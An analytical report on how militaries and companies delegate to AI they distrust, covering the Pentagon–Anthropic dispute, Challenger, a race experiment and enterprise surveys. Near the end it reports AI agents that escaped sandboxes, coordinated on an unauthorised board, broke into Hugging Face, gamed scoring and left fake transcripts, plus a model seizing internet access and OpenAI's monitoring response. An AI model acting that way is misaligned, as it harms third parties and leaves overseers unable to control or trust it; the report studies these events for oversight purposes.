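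This argument supports the whole programme better than it supports any single deployment. A country that ignored military AI for ten years might well lose a war as a result, but spending an extra month testing one model is much less likely to cause a defeat. Yet the 30-day rule applies to every new release. Hegseth did not estimate either risk.

In practice, the services have moved more slowly than the memo called for. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that all three main services routinely took three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. The Army may need separate authorisations for its office network and for equipment in the field, and no service has to accept another's tests. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, attributes much of the problem to a lack of common standards. Congress had also ordered the Pentagon, in the defence act it passed in December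 2025, to set security standards for AI that cover tampering and supply-chain attacks. The delay therefore reflects both distrust of AI and ordinary bureaucracy.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same memo directed officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic would not agree to this term for Claude, which the armed forces and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what followed.

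Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what might happen if it made a mistake. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not lift the two restrictions by 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a law for essential industries to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

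Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

The Pentagon's written justification came three days later. Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Both are fears that a developer could compromise its own model. But the evidence before the court was that Anthropic could not see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to the court, that left only the claim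 that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

Officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. The court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

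But in a second case, under a different law, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security tasks, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, describes the law as rarely used and notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

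The majority's fear has some basis. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon already has, but it trains every replacement, and a rule favouring the newest models would make replacements frequent. Tests would catch a model that openly refused orders but might miss one that failed only in rare circumstances. However, every supplier poses this risk, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only one.

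Anthropic doubted its model's reliability and tried to slow the delegation of lethal decisions to it. It could do this only by contract, because it could not enforce its limits technically. The Pentagon instead doubted the supplier, and used that doubt to get rid of a company that wanted to limit autonomy. In Feaver's terms, Anthropic worried about "never" and the Pentagon about "always". Strategic Air Command had objected to locks because someone else might prevent a weapon from working when a commander needed it, and Hegseth objected to Anthropic's restrictions for much the same reason.

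The dispute was about permitted uses, however, rather than actual ones. An "any lawful use" contract lets the Pentagon consider a model for an autonomous weapon, but the weapon would still have to pass the directive's review or qualify for an exception. The court's account does not show that the Pentagon had given Claude, or any model that replaced it, the power to kill without a person's approval.

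### What commanders have handed over

The clearest wartime use of AI since the January memo has been American targeting in the war with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that people made the final decisions. If so, the AI's role was advice or approval on the scale used earlier, not delegation of autonomy. But the pace of the strikes left little time for each decision, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the final decision. An official count of human approvals would be little help in judging how many involved any real checking.

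In Ukraine, jamming has done more than official strategy to increase the autonomy of drones. A pilot who loses the radio link usually loses the drone, so developers on both sides have built drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher who studied Ukraine's programmes, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone counts as semi-autonomous because a person selects the target.

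At those rates, a commander could tolerate quite unreliable software. Suppose that a pilot's drone hits 15 times in 100 and a self-steering one hits 75 times. If the software wrecked a third of 100 self-steering drones before they reached their targets, the rest would still score 50 hits. A commander would be much less tolerant of errors that killed friendly troops.

Weapons that choose their own targets are older than today's AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, has been on sale since the 1990s. A radar gives off a distinctive signal, so the drone is unlikely to mistake a civilian for one. A commander can therefore delegate the choice of target with less fear of error than if the weapon were choosing which people to attack.

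These cases help explain why armed forces automate conventional weapons but are more reluctant to automate nuclear ones. In conventional fighting, the side that hesitates suffers immediately, and one mistake rarely decides the war. A mistaken nuclear launch could destroy both countries, and states with well-protected nuclear forces have time to wait. Distrust therefore has the most influence where waiting does little harm. A state would be under more pressure to automate if an enemy could find and destroy its nuclear forces, and Shanahan warns that AI may soon make hidden submarines and mobile missiles easier to track.

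American leaders have kept pressing for speed in conventional forces. In June 2026 Trump directed the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces in what he called "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". It would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*).

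*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plan of 30 November, which Vincent obtained. Under the plan, officials are to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress did not act in time.

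The command's approved mission is to lead the Pentagon in autonomous warfare by working with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and at scale. But an unmanned drone can still have a remote pilot who approves every shot. The plan shows that the Pentagon wants many more machines that could act alone, but not how many will be allowed to. That will depend on the review of the directive, whether Congress writes the directive into law, and how often officials use the waiver.

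## How people and organisations decide when they cannot measure a risk

Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, but he gave no figure for either risk. Most formal arguments about delegation, whether they predict caution or haste, describe a deployer that compares two such figures. Real deployers seldom have them. Experiments, studies of managers and one well-documented disaster suggest that people without these figures don't simply estimate them and compare the estimates.

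### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) set out the standard demonstration of how people treat ambiguity, or unknown odds. In a simple version from RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making*, one urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People offered money for drawing a particular colour tend to choose the first urn, whichever colour wins.

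EconPort, a teaching website, describes another version that shows why this troubles theorists of rational choice. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, most people switch to the bet on black or yellow, because they know that 60 of the 90 balls will win. No estimate of the number of black balls justifies both choices, because the first makes sense only if there are fewer than 30 and the second only if there are more.

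Ellsberg thought many reasonable people choose like this deliberately, and proposed a rule to describe how they do it. Under this rule, people work out the average payoff of each option twice, once with their best guess at the probabilities and once with the worst probabilities they find plausible. The more they trust their best guess, the more weight they give the first result.

Suppose the deployer in the running example, with 10 to gain and 100 to lose, guesses that the chance of compromise is 5% but cannot rule out 20%. Deployment is worth 4.5 on average at 5% and −12 at 20%. If the deployer gives its best guess a weight of *c* and the 20% figure the rest, deployment is worth 16.5*c* − 12, which is positive only when *c* is above about 73%. A deployer with less confidence than that will reject the model even if waiting would reveal nothing. Competition can override this kind of distrust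 too. If a rival is certain to take the prize when the deployer holds back, and coming second means a loss of 10, the weight needed falls to about 12%.

Ambiguity aversion may also be less common than the urns suggest. In *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann found it when people had a moderate chance of winning something. When the bets involved losses or unlikely events, most people either did not mind ambiguity or preferred it. An earlier version, *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), reports more than 500 participants. Some previous experiments had found aversion when a loss was unlikely, so the question is still open. A backdoor in a leading model is an unlikely loss, so people's caution about ambiguous chances of winning is a poor guide to how they will treat it.

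Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* offers a different explanation of the original result. In most such experiments someone else knows what is in the urn, so people may be avoiding a bet against a better-informed party. When Chen removed the other party's advantage but left the odds unknown, people preferred the ambiguous bet.

If Chen is right, people should be warier of a compromised model than of a misaligned one, even when the two seem equally likely and equally harmful. Whoever planted a backdoor knows about it, as the owners of Crypto AG knew about the ones in their machines, but the developer of a misaligned model may know no more about the misalignment than its customers do.

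### Targets and ruin

Managers seem to pay little attention to probabilities even when they have them. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) reviewed studies of executives and concluded that they are "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely an outcome is, concentrate on whether they are meeting critical performance targets, and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. In *Risk Taking*, Shapira later surveyed about 700 managers and found that they thought more in scenarios than in probabilities.

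Such a manager might hardly react if a security team raised its estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 3%. The manager would probably react much more to news that an agent had deleted a competitor's database, or that the competitor had halved its costs.

Managers who are below a target tend to take more risk to reach it if failure would not ruin them. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* tested 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When the possible losses were survivable, 71% of them preferred the riskier option for returns below their target. The researchers then introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, and 64% of those 75 switched to avoiding risk.

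In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) looked for the same pattern in companies' decisions. They studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995 and recorded when each expanded its factories, a risk that was hard to reverse because the machinery was specialised and the firms guaranteed jobs for life. As performance fell further below target, smaller firms expanded less, while larger firms either expanded more or did not change. Audia and Greve think managers focus on the target or the point at which the firm would fail, whichever is closer. Managers of large firms would then focus on the target, because their firms can survive many bad years.

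If AI delegation works the same way, a big company that has fallen behind its rivals should be among the most willing to hand control to agents it distrusts, while a small company that one bad failure could bankrupt should be reluctant to do so. In the race models, a private loss deters companies in proportion to its size and probability, but the managers in these studies reacted mainly to whether a loss threatened survival. A large company might therefore ignore a private loss that would stop it in the models. Eleven shipbuilders are thin evidence for this, and Audia and Greve also found signs that large firms are slower to change anything, which would make them slower to delegate.

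### Retreat to routine

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, expect an organisation to become less adventurous when something threatens its vital interests. They predict that its members will take in less information, a few people near the top will take control, and everyone will fall back on what they have practised most.

Leaders tighten control mainly when the threat comes from outside and the group expects to win. Members then rally behind their leaders and ignore anyone who proposes a different plan. If members blame the organisation's own failings, or expect to lose, Staw and colleagues predict that leaders will lose authority, dissent will grow and control will loosen. A rival's new AI system is an outside threat, so it may silence people who doubt the company's own AI. The discovery that the company's own model is compromised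 looks more like an internal failing, so it may make colleagues more willing to listen to those doubters.

If people fall back on routine when they cannot measure a risk, this would slow delegation only where people still do the work. In a company whose agents have written most of the software for two years, the routine is to let the agents write it, and the engineers who remember the old way may have left. As companies come to depend on AI, the habit that once slowed delegation could therefore lead them to continue it.

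The evidence for threat rigidity is mixed. Staw and colleagues built their argument from earlier research rather than new data, and much of what they cite about individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. They also thought falling back on routine could be the right response when circumstances were changing only gradually. More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and colleagues, 2025) still lists which kinds of threat produce rigidity, and under what conditions, as questions for future research. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests organisations can reduce the effect with methods such as crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and speak up.

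### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel rockets.

NASA knew before the Challenger accident that the shuttle's O-rings were faulty. On earlier flights hot gas had eroded some of them and leaked past others, which the designers had never intended. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, how officials found the damage reassuring. On one flight the gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this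 to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. He argued that the crack shows the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

The people involved disagreed enormously about the danger. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the lower figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates for the main engines alone varied at least as widely:

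| Source of the estimate | Chance of engine failure per flight |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA had some relevant data from a safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

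The shuttle's record was too short to show which estimate was right. It had flown 24 times without a loss, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight. Someone who initially thought 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the lower figure after those flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

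Feynman also found that NASA had lowered its standards. It first applied an aviation rule that counted any crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared, it counted only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel rockets, warned NASA in a conference call that the rockets' O-rings might not seal in the cold forecast for the morning. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The worst leak of gas past a ring had occurred on that launch, but gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so the data were ambiguous. NASA's managers challenged the advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he had been asked to quantify his concerns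 and could not. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then returned to the call and recommended launching.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a flight was safe. That night it had tried to prove that the flight was unsafe, and it could not. When nobody can measure a risk, requiring proof of danger allows the launch, whereas requiring proof of safety would stop it.

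The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires officials to verify that a weapon has passed realistic tests, while Hegseth's memo requires them to remove testing "blockers". An official with doubts about an AI model would be more likely to delay it under the directive than under the memo.

In the influential book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures. Vaughan rejected the popular account that they broke the rules under schedule pressure and knowingly risked the crew's lives. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed it, decided that there was still a safety margin and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. Damage on the next flight then looked normal unless it was worse. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By the eve of the launch, NASA expected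 numbers from anyone who wanted to reverse years of such decisions, and the engineers could not quantify their concern.

Feynman was harsher, writing that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". The difference matters for proposals to make AI deployers liable for failures, because a penalty may deter managers who know they are gambling but will do less to restrain those who believe they have a margin of safety.

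An organisation that uses AI agents could normalise small failures in the same way, such as an agent occasionally exceeding its permissions without causing harm. A backdoor could be worse because it may cause no trouble until someone triggers it. A company with a compromised model might see years of good service and no warning signs like the damaged O-rings that NASA explained away.

After the accident, NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years. It then flew for nearly 15 years without another death, though Big Think notes that an incident on the second flight after the pause raises the question of how much of this was luck. In 2003 NASA lost Columbia after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The earlier accident had made NASA cautious about O-rings, but it still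 treated surviving a problem as evidence that the problem was safe.

### A race with known odds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people take risks when they have a direct rival, which NASA did not have for its launches. They paired volunteers online and asked each to act as a company in a technology race.

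In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, whatever the other player chose. After the fifth round and each later round, there was a 20% chance that the race would end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

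A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all the points earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

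Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither came true. They expected fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the share of unsafe choices from the second round onwards was 56% in both groups. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to affect how often they chose unsafe development, but found no link.

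A player who did calculate might also have paid little attention to the maximum. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. If both players are safe in every round, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright but risks a setback. The player's expected score is about 99 points when the maximum is 90%, which makes the chance of a setback 10%, and about 103 points when the maximum is 60%. The first unsafe choice is very tempting in either case, although a player who was unsafe in every round would do far worse when the maximum is 90% than when it is 60%.

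The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members chose unsafe development 64% of the time, somewhat more often than the others. But the group had a much larger share of South Africans, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

The other results are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two reckless players will seem to copy each other even if they don't. When the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the link shrank by more than half and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

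The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Players who had just been unsafe were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again when they were ahead. The first pattern, but not the second, fits what March and Shapira found about managers below a target and what Stafford and colleagues predicted for states behind in a race.

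This experiment tests how people handle known risks under rivalry, not how they handle ambiguity, because each player saw their own accumulated chance of a setback on the screen. A company that suspects a backdoor has no such number. Hiding the number from players would show whether ambiguity makes them more cautious or more inclined to copy their opponent.

The setback is also an imperfect stand-in for a compromised model. It was a private loss, as the loss from sabotage usually is, but only a winner could suffer it. A player who was behind could therefore gamble knowing that the risk would matter only if the gamble succeeded. An army whose weapons contained a backdoor could be harmed whether it was winning or losing, so it would have more reason for caution than these players did.

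### Language models in the same race

As companies delegate more, AI agents may make some of these choices themselves. In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). All their results are exploratory. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

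The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. The table shows the share of unsafe choices by people and by five of the models. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
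| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, as a calculating player might, while the two GPT models showed no consistent response. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing unsafe development on essentially every turn at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano made unsafe choices at nearly the same overall rate as people, but its choices depended much less than theirs on what its opponent had just done.

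The models may have produced these results without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Most of the models in the race were also small, cheap versions, so stronger ones might behave differently.

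The two GPT models' choices depended far more on their instructions than on the odds. Across all the models tested this way, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks had made almost no difference to their choices. If business agents respond the same way as these models, a company that lets an agent decide how much risk to take will have made much of that decision when it writes the agent's instructions.

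## What businesses and AI developers did with agents they had reason to distrust

By 2026 companies were making choices like those in the experiments, but with their own software and customers at stake. In July OpenAI had to decide what to do about agents that had attacked another company. These decisions are better evidence than the experiments, in which people risked a few pounds and the language models risked nothing. But most of the information about businesses comes from surveys, some paid for by firms that sell security products.

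### Approval for changes to live systems

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks its readers how far they let AI agents change production systems, the live systems customers use. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that support for unreviewed changes fell sharply between July and August 2026. The June figure comes from Machine Learning Times and may use a slightly different base of respondents.

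| Among organisations that deploy agents | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow some production changes after automated tests alone, or are building towards it | About two-thirds | 75% | 56% |
| The same, counting only people who make the final decision to buy AI | – | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | – | 20% | 42% |

Of the 140 respondents to the August survey, 16% had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. The 19-point fall is much larger than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which is about nine points. But the sample was not random, since VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to answer. A separate group also answered each month.

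August's group also included a larger share of people who make the final decision to buy AI, 53% compared with 44% in July. This should have raised the figure, not lowered it, because in both months these buyers were more willing than the other respondents to allow unreviewed changes.

The surveys do not show why support fell. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack in July, and this could have contributed, but Plumb reports no question that would link the two. The heads of AI companies called for a common slowdown in September, too late to affect the August figure. The June figure suggests that July was unusually high, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Some of the fall may also have been among organisations that only planned to allow such changes. The 56% in August combines the 32% of organisations that already allowed them and the 24% still building towards them.

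In August, 61% of organisations that tested their agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer in the past year. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, on the July survey, found that companies with this experience were the most likely to remove human review. Greater autonomy may have led to the failures rather than the reverse, because a company that lets its agents release a hundred changes a week will see more failures than one that lets them release two.

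Companies wanted to keep human approval, but the share who expected human review to be the reliability spending that grew most over the next year did not rise. It was 31% in July and 30% in August. Meanwhile, the share using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59%. These companies seem to have wanted automated tests as well as a person's approval, and that approval may become a formality, as it did with Claude Code's permission prompts.

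### More autonomy than oversight

Other surveys found more delegation. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers, 70% said their organisations let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

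The 70% is consistent with VentureBeat's 56% because it includes any company that has handed over even a minor decision, such as resetting passwords. Only about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production system with nobody checking, which is close to the 32% in VentureBeat's August survey. Companies appear to delegate small decisions widely and keep people in charge of changes that could harm customers, as the theory of irreversible investment would predict.

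Many decision-makers feel both competitive pressure and distrust. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. More than half said their teams' AI could act without routine review. To stay competitive, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of that group, or about 79% of all respondents, also wanted more effective controls. More respondents put governance and access controls among their highest priorities (45%) than deploying AI as quickly as possible (26%).

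Programmers have also used AI more while remaining wary of it. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a later Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals, in which workplace use of agents had risen sharply over the past year, most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security. The surveys used different questions, so the 82% does not show that distrust kept rising. Together they show that AI use can grow rapidly despite widespread distrust, though it might have grown faster without it.

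A survey of 202 technology and security leaders gives the clearest sign that distrust stops projects. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, conducted it for the security company Cequence. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that organisations had dropped or indefinitely paused 30% of their pilots with agents. Security was a major factor in nearly half of those cases, or about 15% of all pilots. Yet 46% of the organisations were already expanding their use of agents across several departments.

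Many of the abandoned agents still had passwords and access to production systems, so they posed some risk to companies that no longer benefited from them.

Managers' answers are an unreliable record of what their companies do. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the access their tasks required. In Zorz's article, 84% claimed to know how AI reached their data and systems, far more than could audit each action. Security companies also benefit from alarming results. Cequence paid for one of these surveys, and Zorz quotes an executive of Illumio, another security company.

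### What users do as they gain experience

Usage logs avoid some of these problems because they record what people did. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports such data for Claude Code. Among users with around 750 sessions, over 40% of sessions ran without any approvals, compared with 20% among new users.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step towards letting the agent work and watching for problems. This probably explains the difference, since users who approve each step have little need to interrupt. Part of the difference may also arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

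Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The growth was gradual, with no jump when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that users' growing confidence contributed.

That confidence can exceed what the evidence supports. A user who saw 750 sessions without a serious accident could be 95% sure only that serious accidents happen in fewer than 0.4% of sessions, and would have learned almost nothing about whether the agent had a hidden backdoor. But most of the work was low-risk. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible.

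These logs cover only customers of Anthropic, which sells the agent. They still deserve more weight than the surveys do in judging whether users loosen control as they become familiar with an agent. The logs predate the events of July 2026, so they cannot show how users reacted to them. Anthropic itself made auto mode the default for smaller customers in August, the month after Mythos 5's attacks during AISI's exercise.

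### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, with each agent in a separate sandbox. The agents nevertheless found a way to communicate, and many joined an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026).

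METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, and they spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating.

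The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. That aim was narrow, but their pursuit of it harmed other companies. Nobody outside OpenAI had altered the agents, and they were highly competent. They were misaligned in the sense used here, because their training had led them to seek a good score in ways OpenAI had not intended.

The investigation lasted only six days and focused on a single week, and the investigators could not question the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake. This is a serious problem because anyone who reviews an agent's work afterwards depends on an accurate record of it.

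Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after this episode, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies and wanted independent researchers to investigate the worst of them. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

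### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first restricted what its models could do on its own research computers. It halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research computers, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions.

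On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Other research and work on customer products continued.

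Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was concerned about a forthcoming model, Astra, which had played no part in that attack. On 7 August the company had said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the level at which its own safety rules required stronger protection. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security standards. A capable hacking model is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it is perfectly obedient, so only part of this caution was about whether OpenAI could trust its models.

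The restrictions on Astra moved work to other models more than they reduced it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the week after 7 August. Use by other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by about 2%.

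OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and its staff stopped using the most advanced ones. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL. This time the pause restricted delegation itself, because OpenAI's researchers had been using some of the withdrawn models for their own work.

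### The conditions for starting again

Before July, OpenAI monitored mainly the activities it considered most dangerous. From August, it required monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activities it covered.

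OpenAI's rules for a serious alarm also shifted the burden of proof. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At Morton Thiokol, by contrast, engineers with doubts had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. An hour is slow for stopping a fast attack, but short compared with an attack that lasted days.

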